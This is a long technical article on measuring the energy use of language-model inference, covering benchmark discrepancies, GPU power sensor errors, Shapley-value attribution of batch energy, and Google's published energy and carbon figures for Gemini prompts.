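The difference in answer length appears to narrow the gap between the two benchmarks. In batched tests by Caravaca and colleagues on an A100, raising the output from 100 to 900 tokens multiplied energy use by 11 on average. If AI Energy Score's answers really are ten tokens long, its result would have been well above 1.72 Wh with answers as long as ML.ENERGY's. The combined effect of batching and software would then be larger than 43-fold, but nobody can calculate how much larger without the official run settings.

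Even the batched results disagree. ML.ENERGY's figure fell from 0.28 to 0.04 Wh between versions, a factor of seven, more than the sixfold gap between benchmarks that Elsworth and colleagues point out. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter lists updated software and hardware and a rewritten test program among the changes in version 3.0, but the two totals are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

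Caravaca and colleagues used the same number and type of GPU as ML.ENERGY 3.0 and also ran the model at 16 bits, but they measured about 1.0 joule per generated token, compared with 0.4 in ML.ENERGY. One likely reason is that they count energy over the whole run, whereas ML.ENERGY counts it only when the batch is full. Batch sizes and prompt lengths may also differ.

### Conversion factors

Oviedo and colleagues try to make such results comparable by converting them all to H100s running at 8-bit precision. They divide 16-bit results by 1.7, the average throughput gain that Nvidia reports for switching to 8 bits. This reduces AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh to 1.01 Wh and Caravaca and colleagues' 0.08 Wh to 0.05 Wh. They leave ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh unchanged, though it is also a 16-bit result, because they assume that four H100s at 16 bits are equivalent to eight at 8 bits. Dividing it by 1.7 would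 give 0.024 Wh, much further below the range of 0.05 to 0.17 Wh that their own model gives for the middle half of queries.

The factor itself is doubtful. A gain in throughput produces an equal saving in energy only if the power draw stays the same, and it depends on the GPU being busy. In the Michigan group's tests, 8-bit versions saved only about a tenth of the energy in large batches, a factor of 1.1, and used more than the 16-bit versions in small ones. Dividing a result at batch size one by 1.7 therefore has little support. In unbatched tests, Delavande and colleagues found that an 8-bit integer format often took two to three times as much energy per written token as 32-bit numbers. (The H100's built-in 8-bit floating-point format avoids some of that conversion work and would probably do better.)

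Available memory also affects how much energy compression saves. When Caravaca and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single L4, a small GPU whose memory the 16-bit version nearly fills, the compressed versions saved a lot of energy. They saved less on two L4s, where memory was no longer short, so a single factor for the saving cannot fit both cases.

Oviedo and colleagues also multiply results from Nvidia's newer B200 by 2.8 to estimate what an H100 would use. That figure is the gain in throughput per GPU, but a B200 also draws more power than an H100, so the energy saving is smaller. The Michigan group measured a median energy saving of 35%, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5. For DeepSeek R1, the H100 estimate is 20.9 Wh per query using the throughput factor and about 11.5 Wh using the Michigan group's energy factor.

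Allowances for energy used by the rest of the data centre are just as inconsistent. According to Elsworth and colleagues, AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for the host and then applying a PUE of 1.2, while MIT Technology Review doubled ML.ENERGY's results. Applying each rule to the corresponding benchmark's 2025 figure for Llama 3.1 70B narrows the gap from 6.2-fold to 4.8-fold without any new measurement.

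### Ranking models one request at a time

Elsworth and colleagues object that a batch size of one probably doesn't represent commercial services and should raise the energy per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues write that tests under such conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20, and they warn policymakers against alarmist claims drawn from narrow benchmarks. Both teams work for companies that sell AI services, but Luccioni's own experiments with Delavande and Pierrard support them on batching.

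The range of 4 to 20 is less secure. Oviedo and colleagues get it by comparing AI Energy Score's result and two estimates from the International Energy Agency with their own modelled figures, after the division by 1.7. For Llama 3.1 70B, this gives a factor of 11. Comparing the 16-bit GPU measurements directly gives a factor of 43, so their range may be too low for this model.

The AI Energy Score documentation states that large services use bigger batches, but that the benchmark fixes the batch size at one so that differences between scores come from the models and not from how they were served. Anyone can submit an open model through the project's portal or run the published code. Google's measurement, by contrast, relies on internal company data. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike some earlier studies, their method does not control for hardware differences or aim for ease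 of measurement.

A test that poorly predicts the energy use of a commercial service can still rank models correctly if their order stays the same as the batch grows. The data from Caravaca and colleagues include 19 models that ran on a single H100 both one request at a time and in batches. The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Of the 171 pairs of models, 25 change places, and many but not all of these are near-ties.

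| GPU energy per prompt | One prompt | Batched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE (14 billion parameters, 2.7 billion active) | 0.254 Wh | 0.0152 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.279 Wh | 0.0075 Wh |
| Mythalion 13B | 0.444 Wh | 0.0240 Wh |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.751 Wh | 0.0231 Wh |

Qwen1.5-MoE uses 9% less energy than Llama 3.1 8B on a single prompt but twice as much in a batch. For one request, the GPU fetches only the few sub-networks that each token needs. In a large batch, different tokens need different sub-networks, so the GPU probably fetches nearly all of them. Mythalion, a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, uses less energy than Mistral Small on a single prompt but loses that advantage in a batch, probably because its multi-head attention requires large caches.

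Such changes would affect the star ratings. If the 19 models were rated as one class, with the energy range divided into five equal bands, at least seven would get a different rating in the batched test, including Mythalion, which would drop from four stars to two.

Rankings are safer when the differences are large, as no pair changed places when one model used at least twice as much energy as the other on a single prompt. That threshold comes from 300-token answers, though, and a test with ten-token answers mostly measures how efficiently a model processes the prompt. Giving every model the same answer length also leaves out the extra energy used by models that tend to give longer answers.

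Batch size one is realistic for someone who runs a model on their own machine and sends it one request at a time. A company choosing between Qwen1.5-MoE and Llama 3.1 8B for a busy service would pick the wrong model if it relied on the single-prompt test.

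## Power sensors and shared batches: measuring one request

Most benchmark figures for AI energy use are based on readings from a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. These readings contain errors, and dividing them among the requests in a batch can introduce more.

Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies on saving energy in inference and counted the tools they used. NVML, Nvidia's software library for reading its GPUs' sensors, appeared in 28 studies, and nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on that library, in 15. Another 11 used CodeCarbon, a package that also estimates carbon emissions, and only six used an external power meter. More than half of the studies, 63, named no tool at all. (The reviewers also write that 117 studies relied solely on software. That is the total minus the six with external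 meters, so it includes the 63 whose tools are unknown.)

### What each instrument covers

| Instrument | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NVML, nvidia-smi, Zeus | GPU board | Host processors, memory, fans, power conversion |
| RAPL | Processors and, on many machines, memory | GPUs and everything else |
| CodeCarbon | GPU, processors, an estimate for memory | Fans, power conversion, other parts |
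| Server's own sensors | The whole server | Cooling and losses elsewhere in the building |
| Wall meter | Everything plugged into it | Cooling and losses elsewhere in the building |

On all but the oldest and cheapest Nvidia cards, the sensor is a resistor of known resistance in the GPU's power supply line. The voltage across the resistor gives the current, and the current times the supply voltage gives the power. Zeus, the measuring library from the group behind ML.ENERGY, reads NVML, as *Kareus* (2026) notes, so it has NVML's limits.

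RAPL is Intel's equivalent for processors. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between RAPL and power at the socket on Intel machines but found no similar evidence for AMD processors. On a two-GPU server, Luo and colleagues found that RAPL differed from the server's own processor sensors by only 0.1 to 0.6%, but they had no external meter to check the server's total.

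*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these instruments in one open-source benchmark. It records GPU, processor, memory and whole-server power on a common clock and labels each sample with the model's current stage, prefill or decode. Users can see which component and which stage used the energy without buying a meter. The labels work well when all requests move through the stages together. With continuous batching, however, the GPU may be processing one user's prompt while generating another's answer, so a single label for that moment will be partly wrong.

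A wall meter measures the power drawn by the whole server, but not how much each component uses. External meters also take effort to install and are impractical across a large cluster, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). Large operators can use sensors in the servers' power supplies instead, as Google did for Gemini.

### A sensor that works part-time

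A program that samples power reads the sensor at intervals and adds up the results:

energy ≈ sum of (power reading × time since the previous reading)

This works if each reading represents the whole interval. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested that assumption on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. They ran a program that switched the GPU between high and low power at a chosen rate, then used the readings to work out which moments the sensor had measured. On the A100, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so power use during the other 75 doesn't affect it. In one test, nvidia-smi reported anywhere from 80 to 200 watts for the same short calculation, repeated four times.

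The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap. Its default reading is an average over one second, so a short job may end before the reading catches up with the real load. On some other cards, the meaning of the default reading changed with the driver version. The "instant" GPU reading was worse on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. It included the CPU's power and covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity.

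Yang and colleagues measured the resulting errors by putting a meter between the power supply and the GPU and running nine programs, including image recognition and a small language model. When they ran each program once and relied on nvidia-smi, the average energy error was 39%. They then repeated each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, with short pauses on the A100 so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work. They also discarded the start of each run and corrected for the delay. Together, these steps reduced the average error to 5%.

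That last 5% comes from the resistors, whose resistance varies slightly from card to card. Nvidia's documentation at the time listed the accuracy as within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load, to about 5% in most cases, or 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, the documentation now also suggests 5%. The error is nearly proportional to the load on any one card, so it affects comparisons between cards but hardly affects comparisons between programs on the same card.

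AMD's sensors have similar problems. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that power readings on the MI250X are running averages that lag when the load changes, so only readings from the middle of a steady phase are reliable.

### Reading the counter instead

Many data-centre GPUs also have a cumulative energy counter, which works like a household electricity meter. A program reads the counter before and after a task and subtracts, so it can't miss energy by sampling power too rarely. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, used the counter on H100 and H200 GPUs because power readings averaged over a second are too slow for short answers.

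The counter's update interval also limits how precisely it can measure short runs. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) reports that the counter advanced once every 100 milliseconds on two H100s. A reading can therefore be up to 100 milliseconds out of date, which could cause an error of up to about 5% in a two-second measurement and up to 50% in a 200-millisecond one. This is why Chkir and colleagues had their models write at least 200 tokens, which took about two seconds or more. Each token took 11 to 26 milliseconds, so the models wrote several tokens between updates, and only the average energy per token could be measured.

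*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) deals with the same limit by interpolating between counter readings to estimate the energy of each call to the model. Individual GPU operations often last less than a millisecond, which is far too short for the counters to measure. When no fast external meter is available, *Magneton* (2025) records an operation's inputs and replays it many times. Long measurements also warm the GPU, which makes it draw more power, so *Kareus* measures each piece of work for five seconds and then lets the GPU cool for another five.

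Many workstation and consumer cards lack the energy counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes sampling power instead on such cards, and labels every energy figure with the method used. On one Blackwell server card, nvidia-smi's list of available readings indicated that there was no counter, but NVML could read one.

The two methods agree closely over long, repetitive runs. *MelT* (2026) reports tests of audio-processing software in which they came within 1% of each other. This agreement is weak evidence that either method is accurate, because a steady load hides gaps in sampling, and a miscalibrated card would shift both readings by the same amount if they depend on the same resistors.

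### Checks at the socket

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, compared several tools with a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s. They trained 500 small image models on one of the GPUs and measured each roughly 12-second pass through the training data. For single passes, nvidia-smi's energy figures correlated with the meter's at only 0.64. nvidia-smi was supposed to take ten samples a second, but in 39% of the passes it returned ten or fewer in total. Reading NVML directly raised the correlation to 0.99.

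Over whole training runs, nvidia-smi also reached a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values, but its figures were too low. The median run used 67 Wh and the median error was 8.3 Wh, about 12%. A tool with a high correlation ranks runs well but can still get their totals wrong. The reference value is itself partly an estimate, because Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power used by the rest of the server from the meter's reading. The part that no internal sensor covered drew 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when its processors and memory were under heavy load, and they used 811 watts as their estimate.

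They also tested CodeCarbon, which adds NVML's figure for the GPU to RAPL's for the processors and assumes 3 watts for every 8 GB of memory. The server had 2,000 GB, so CodeCarbon assumed 750 watts, but the memory actually drew about 12 watts. CodeCarbon's total was still about 10% too low because it doesn't measure the fans, power supplies and other parts. The overestimate for memory made up for most of that missing power, so on a server with less memory, the same formula would have underestimated the total by much more.

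Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, checked CodeCarbon on a more ordinary machine, a workstation with an RTX 4090. He plugged the workstation into a cheap household energy meter and used a camera and software to read the display. Across 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20 to 30% below the meter's readings. Fischer also tested the simplest method, multiplying the running time by a fixed 300 watts, and found errors of up to 40% in either direction. This method overestimated the energy use of small models and underestimated that of large ones. The most demanding model drew 534 watts at the socket.

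These corrections apply to one workstation, but CodeCarbon should underestimate energy use on most machines because it leaves out parts that always use some power.

### Dividing the energy of a batch

With an accurate total for a batch of identical requests, dividing by their number is enough. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured such batches and described the energy with a simple formula:

energy of the batch = fixed energy + number of writing steps × energy per step

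The energy a batch uses has a fixed part, mostly from reading the prompts, and a part that grows with the length of the answers, because each step adds one token to every request. For a batch of 16 requests with 4,000-token prompts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama on an H200 used 1.19 kJ when the answers were 10 tokens long and 5.93 kJ when they were 512. Each request used five times as much energy with the longer answers, but the energy per written token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J. The two totals imply a fixed part of about 1.1 kJ, which is 92% of the energy for the 10-token answers and 18% for the 512-token answers.

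Dividing a batch's energy among its requests is harder when the requests differ. In an invented example, request A uses 100 J alone and request B uses 60 J alone, but batched together they use only 120 J. How should the 120 J be divided between them?

One way to divide a batch's energy among its requests is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. It assigns each request the energy that request adds, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. If A joins first, it adds 100 J and B adds the remaining 20 J. If B joins first, it adds 60 J and A adds the remaining 60 J. The averages are 80 J for A and 40 J for B.

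Now suppose that A has a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer, and B a 1,700-token prompt and a 100-token answer. Other rules give very different results:

| Rule for dividing 120 J | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 80 J | 40 J |
| In proportion to energy used alone | 75 J | 45 J |
| In proportion to written tokens | 96 J | 24 J |
| Equal shares | 60 J | 60 J |
| In proportion to all tokens | 30 J | 90 J |

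Splitting the energy by total tokens assigns 90 J to B, 50% more than it would have used alone, because nearly all of B's tokens are in its prompt and processing a prompt token takes far less energy than generating an output token.

### JouleShare

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, measured how large such errors are on real hardware. Their system, JouleShare, computes exact Shapley values for groups of eight requests. For n requests, the value for request i is

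φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ E(S with i) − E(S) ]

S stands for each possible set of the other requests, including the empty set, |S| is the number of requests in S, and E is the energy the GPU uses to serve a set. The factorials count the orders in which the members of S join before request i. Using the formula requires the energy of every subset, so JouleShare ran and measured all 255 non-empty subsets of eight requests.

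The team did this for 80 groups, once with all requests starting together and once with continuous batching, where a new request arrived every half second. The 40,800 measured runs covered four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four kinds of request, mostly on an Nvidia A800, a variant of the A100. Compared with serving the eight requests one at a time, starting them together used 77% less energy and continuous batching used 69% less.

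The team then divided each batch's energy by all tokens, prompt and answer, and compared the result with the Shapley values. Their error measure adds up the differences for all requests and divides by the batch's energy, which gives 0.440 on average, or 0.458 with continuous batching. Each misplaced joule counts twice in that sum, once for the request that pays too much and once for the one that pays too little. The token split therefore charges 22 to 23% of the energy, roughly a quarter, to the wrong requests. The average hides large differences between the kinds of request:

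| Kind of request | Average prompt | Average answer | Misassigned, starting together | Misassigned, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69 tokens | 413 tokens | 6% | 8% |
| Reasoning | 100 | 269 | 14% | 14% |
| Long documents | 1,047 | 248 | 29% | 30% |
| Artificial mix of short and long | 1,550 | 234 | 39% | 39% |

The error is small for chat because the prompts are short and the requests resemble each other. It grows when one batch mixes very different prompts. In the worst group, one request had an 8,254-token prompt and a 377-token answer, and another had a 39-token prompt and a 376-token answer. The token split assigned 2,528 J to the first request and 122 J to the second, while their Shapley values were 975 J and 533 J.

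Based on the published figures, counting only written tokens would have misassigned about 10% of that group's energy, compared with 43% when counting all tokens. One group doesn't prove a general rule, and counting only written tokens will also be inaccurate when answers are very short. But much of the error evidently comes from giving tokens read and tokens written the same weight.

A busy service can't replay every subset of its requests, so the team also trained a formula, JCalib, to predict Shapley shares from the lengths of the prompts and answers. It reduced the misassigned energy to 6% when the requests started together and 9% with continuous batching, and it takes about 0.003 milliseconds per request. JCalib has to be trained on measured Shapley values. When the team instead fitted weights for prompt and answer tokens using only the batches' total energy, the misassigned energy was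 18% and 17%, only slightly better than with the plain token split.

### What JouleShare leaves open

Here, energy counts as assigned to the wrong request if the split departs from Shapley's rule. Under that rule, the shares add up to the total, requests with the same effect get equal shares, and a request that adds nothing gets no share. These properties are attractive, but other rules are reasonable too. Someone deciding whether to send request B while A is already running may want to know that B adds 20 J, even though its Shapley value is 40 J. Splitting the energy in proportion to what each request uses alone is also defensible. In the JouleShare tests, this split differed from Shapley's by only 8 to 10% of the batch's energy.

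JouleShare also subtracts the GPU's idle power before dividing the energy between requests, on the grounds that no particular request causes it. The operator still pays for that electricity. If the batch of A and B took two seconds on a GPU that idles at 50 watts, another 100 J would not be assigned to either request, nearly as much as the 120 J that Shapley's rule divides. The processors, fans and power supplies would use further energy.

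Each model was small enough to fit on a single GPU. The number of subsets doubles with every added request, so for groups of 16 the team measured only a sample of the subsets, using 83,456 further runs on an H100. The token split still misassigned about a quarter of the energy, while JCalib's error was 10% for requests that started together and 14% with continuous batching. Commercial batches may contain hundreds of requests, and nobody has tested either method on live traffic at that scale.

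The sensor's weaknesses probably matter less when dividing a batch's energy among its requests. JouleShare samples NVML's power reading every 100 milliseconds, which on an A100-type chip could miss three quarters of the activity. But when the team measured eight groups three times each, the energy of a subset typically varied by only about 1%. A card that reads 5% high does so for every subset, so the shares stay the same.

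### One request or millions

For a single request, both the timing of the sensor's samples and the rule for dividing the batch's energy can change the result severalfold. Over millions of requests, many of these errors cancel. A sensor that samples a busy moment in one request will sample a quiet one in another, as long as its sampling isn't synchronized with the work. Calibration errors also cancel if they are independent. With 10,000 GPUs, each off by about 5% in a random direction, the average would be off by about 0.05%. A shared bias would remain, and Yang and colleagues caution that errors across many GPUs are not guaranteed to cancel. In their energy tests, both GPUs read about 5% low.

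Missing equipment never averages out. A GPU-only figure is just as incomplete after a billion prompts as after one.

The rule for dividing a batch's energy has no effect on the mean over all requests, which is the total energy divided by the number of requests. The ML.ENERGY benchmark reports an average of this kind, so JouleShare's findings don't undermine it, but they do matter for averages over one type of request. A token split would consistently assign too much energy to a company that mostly summarises long documents, and more traffic would not correct the error.

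The median energy per request also depends on the rule for dividing energy among requests. In the worst JouleShare group, the median is 116 J with the token split and 321 J with Shapley values, while the mean is 450 J under any rule.

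## Google's measurement of the Gemini app

Unlike outside testers, Google can meter the machines that run its chatbot and count the prompts they answer. In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about what a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. Crownhart (2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*) called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big technology company with a popular AI product. Jae-Won Chung, a leader of the ML.ENERGY benchmark, told Crownhart that no earlier analysis had been as comprehensive.

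Elsworth and colleagues divided each model's energy equally among the prompts it answered, so they did not have to decide how to split a batch's energy among the requests in it.

### From power supplies to prompts

The team first listed every language model that works behind the app, including those that classify, score and route prompts. Google's records show which computing jobs belong to each model and which machines ran those jobs. A machine here is a host tray, with ordinary processors and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators. Readings from the power supplies show how much power the trays draw. For each model, the team then calculates

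total energy = sum over machines and hours of (power × time assigned to the model × PUE)

using the PUE of the campus where the machine stands. They split this total into parts:

overhead = sum of (power × time assigned × (PUE − 1))

idle energy = sum of (idle power × idle time)

active energy = total energy − overhead − idle energy

The accelerators and the host each get a share of the active energy in proportion to their average power.

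In an invented example, a machine averages 1,000 watts over an hour, including 700 in the accelerators, and spends 12 minutes of that hour idle at 500 watts. At a PUE of 1.1, its total is 1,100 Wh, including 100 Wh of overhead and 100 Wh of idle energy. The accelerators account for 630 of the remaining 900 Wh, and the host for 270. If the machine answered 4,000 prompts in that hour, the energy per prompt is 0.275 Wh. Google's measurement period is a day or longer, so the few prompts that straddle its start or end make no measurable difference.

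| Wh per median prompt, May 2025 | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The right-hand column covers the 10% of Google's data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues used only its first row, 0.10 Wh, to imitate a laboratory benchmark, which measures accelerators alone and keeps them busy. In Google's announcement of the study, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) describe this figure as optimistic at best and a substantial underestimate of the real footprint.

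By the study's full measurement, a prompt in the most efficient tenth of data centres used about 0.17 Wh, roughly 30% less than the average across all data centres. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the difference to higher utilisation, though newer chips or easier prompts could also have contributed.

### The ratio of 1.72

Before rounding, total energy is 1.72 times accelerator energy. Elsworth and colleagues suggest using this ratio to scale up accelerator-only measurements, instead of doubling them as MIT Technology Review did. It is the best available evidence on how much energy GPU-only tests miss in a commercial service, but it describes Google's data centres, which have unusually little overhead, with an average PUE of 1.09. The ratio would be about 2.4 with the PUE of 1.52 from the Uptime Institute's survey.

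Idle machines also use a small share of the energy at Google, about 10% of the total, compared with 7 to 65% of GPU energy in the replays by Lei and colleagues. The two studies define idleness differently, but Google's share is evidently near the low end. Elsworth and colleagues attribute this to software that moves models between machines as demand changes. A smaller operator with fewer models and less traffic may not be able to do the same.

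The ratio also assumes that the accelerator figure reflects ordinary utilisation. An estimate based on a benchmark run at full load must be corrected for utilisation as well. Based on Google's numbers, the full correction is a factor of 0.24 ÷ 0.10, or 2.4 (the match with the previous 2.4 is a coincidence).

### A median of models

Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model and rank the models by that average. They then count up through the ranking until they have covered half of all prompts, and report the average of the model they have reached. Because this method produces no figure for any single prompt, it can't identify a median one. Crownhart nevertheless describes the median prompt as one in the middle of the range of energy demand, and the climate writer Ketan Joshi similarly believes that Google took all the queries in its dataset and picked the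 middle one (Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*).

An invented service with three models shows how this works:

| Model | Average energy per prompt | Share of prompts | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 Wh | 30% | 30% |
| Medium | 0.24 Wh | 45% | 75% |
| Large | 2.00 Wh | 25% | 100% |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the published figure would be 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.64 Wh, and the large model uses 78% of the energy. If the large model's prompts became ten times as long and used 20 Wh each, the mean would rise to 5.1 Wh, but the median would stay at 0.24 Wh.

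Long prompts to the medium model do affect the result, because 0.24 Wh is the mean for that model's prompts. Suppose nine in ten of them use 0.10 Wh and the tenth uses 1.50 Wh. The mean is then 0.24 Wh, though no prompt uses that amount. If all the small model's prompts also use 0.10 Wh, the true median for the whole service is 0.10 Wh. Google's figure may therefore be too high for a typical short question, and it is certainly too low for a long one. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and one of the study's authors, gave Crownhart the example of feeding dozens of books into Gemini and asking for a detailed synopsis. The figure is also too low for reasoning answers.

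Elsworth and colleagues also don't explain how the supporting models enter the ranking. A routing model processes prompts before another model answers them. If Google ranks the routing model separately, with its own prompts, it probably lowers the median, because routing a prompt should take little energy. If Google adds its energy to the answering model's, it raises the median slightly.

### Carbon with and without clean-energy contracts

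Google derives the carbon figure from the energy figure:

emissions per prompt = energy × emission factor + (Scope 1 + Scope 3 emissions) ÷ number of prompts

The scopes come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an international standard for company emissions accounts. Scope 1 covers direct emissions, such as those from backup generators. Scope 2 covers purchased electricity, the first term of the formula. Scope 3 covers the rest of a company's supply chain, here mainly the embodied emissions of the accelerators and host computers.

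A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where the company consumes electricity. The market-based method credits the company for the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, regardless of where the electricity it uses physically comes from. For 2024, Google's data centres had a location-based factor of 345 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, which clean-energy purchases reduced to a market-based factor of 94 grams.

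| Median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Emission factor | 94 g/kWh | 345 g/kWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Direct and embodied emissions | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

Google published only the market-based total, rounded to 0.03 g. The location-based total, calculated from Google's factor, is 2.8 times as high. Embodied emissions make up 30% of the market-based total but 11% of the location-based one, so a reader who sees only the market-based total may overestimate the importance of manufacturing.

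(The carbon figure for the narrow boundary seems to contain a mistake. Elsworth and colleagues give 0.016 g for its electricity, but 0.10 Wh at 94 g/kWh comes to 0.009 g. Their figure matches the 0.17 Wh that includes processors, idle machines and overhead.)

Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, whose earlier estimates the study cites, told The Verge's Justine Calma that Google should have included a location-based result, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (Calma, in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*). In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, David Mytton, who writes about sustainable computing, accepts a market-based figure for an average over a worldwide fleet, but wants the location-based one too because it would show local effects. He adds that leaving it out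 makes it too easy to accuse Google of hiding emissions in its accounts.

The accusation would be only partly fair, since the study gives the factor of 345 for anyone to use. But few people who read "0.03 grams" in a headline will do the multiplication. The amounts are also tiny either way. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley complains that The Verge's headline makes readers suspect a large hidden impact, and asks for the numbers instead. His example is water, but for carbon the number is 0.06 g per prompt.

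The choice of method matters more for the company as a whole, and more each year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 2025 Scope 2 emissions of 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. These totals differ by a factor of 5.4, while the two emission factors for 2024 differed by a factor of 3.7. The location-based figure was 15 times the market-based one in North America but only 1.2 times in Asia Pacific, so the contracts evidently offset a much smaller share of emissions in Asia Pacific.

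Dividing Alphabet's location-based and market-based totals by its energy consumption of 44 TWh gives factors of about 344 and 64 g/kWh. These are approximate because the 44 TWh includes some fuel and the totals cover more than data centres. With these factors, the electricity for a 0.24 Wh prompt would still cause 0.083 g of emissions by the location-based method, but the market-based figure would fall from 0.023 g to 0.015 g. New contracts would have cut the prompt's reported emissions from electricity by about a third, and its reported total by about a quarter, with no change in the prompt or the average grid.

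### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), gives the values as 7.91 Wh at the start and 0.24 Wh at the end. The starting value is more than twice the roughly 3 Wh that de Vries-Gao estimated in 2023 for a ChatGPT prompt, so that much-criticised estimate would have been too low for the median Gemini prompt in May 2024.

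Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better utilisation of the machines. Their product is 32, which matches 33 within rounding.

The breakdown of the 33-fold fall has no separate factor for hardware. The team lists Google's custom chips among the likely causes but credits the fall to software. New chips can't explain most of a fall that happened in a single year, because a similar gain in chip efficiency took seven generations. Ironwood, the newest generation at the time of the study, is about 30 times as energy-efficient as Google's first publicly available TPU, which dates from 2018 according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* (2026).

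Embodied emissions per prompt fell 36-fold, which Elsworth and colleagues explain by fewer machine-hours per prompt. If the machines were similar, a prompt in May 2025 occupied them for about one thirty-sixth as long as before. Smaller models, bigger batches and faster chips would all shorten that time.

Much of the factor of 23 probably comes from replacing one model with another. Vahdat and Dean write that Google uses its larger models to train smaller ones, Flash and Flash-Lite, which it then serves to users. Smaller models can also run in bigger batches without slowing answers. Mytton calls it a safe assumption that newer models replaced older ones during the year. Users still benefit if a small model now does the work of a large one, and Vahdat and Dean write that response quality rose. But if the factor compares two different models, it can't be used to predict how fast any given model's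 energy use will fall.

Google's method of calculating the median can also exaggerate the effect of such a switch. Suppose a service has two models that don't change, one using 8 Wh per prompt and the other 0.25 Wh. If the smaller model's share of prompts grows from 40% to 60%, the median falls 32-fold, from 8 to 0.25 Wh, while the mean falls by only about a third, from 4.9 to 3.35 Wh. The published factors don't show whether something similar but less extreme happened at Google, because Elsworth and colleagues give neither the models' shares of traffic nor the mean for either year.

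The mix of prompts may also have changed between May 2024 and May 2025, since users were not asking a fixed set of questions as in a benchmark. If Google routes prompts by difficulty, more short, easy questions would move traffic to smaller models.

Carbon per prompt fell by a factor of 44, from 1.43 to 0.03 g, which was more than the fall in energy. The extra reduction comes from the market-based emission factor, which dropped from 135 to 94 g/kWh between 2023 and 2024, while the location-based factor dropped only from 366 to 345. With the location-based factors, the fall in carbon is about 35-fold, so hardly any of the extra reduction came from cleaner grids.

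Google's total electricity use still rose by 37% in 2025, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. That total covers everything from search to video hosting and AI training, so it is weak evidence about the Gemini app's own consumption.

### What Google left out

Elsworth and colleagues exclude training, users' devices, outside networks and data storage. They also exclude the network inside the data centre, whose energy they consider negligible for a text prompt, though Mytton points out that they give no number for it. Their water figure, 0.26 mL per prompt, covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use.

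The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app. It excludes images and videos, which can take far more energy, and the AI answers in Google Search. Crouse (2025) reported in *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* that Google told TechRepublic adding other products would mean comparing apples and oranges. That is a reason to keep the products' figures separate, but Google could still publish one for each. Mytton also asks whether the study covers data centres that other companies run for Google, such as the one behind its London cloud region.

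Even for text prompts in the app, Google doesn't name the models or say how many tokens a typical prompt and answer contain. Without these details, outsiders can't convert 0.24 Wh into energy per token or check it against tests of open models. Ren particularly criticised the lack of word and token counts.

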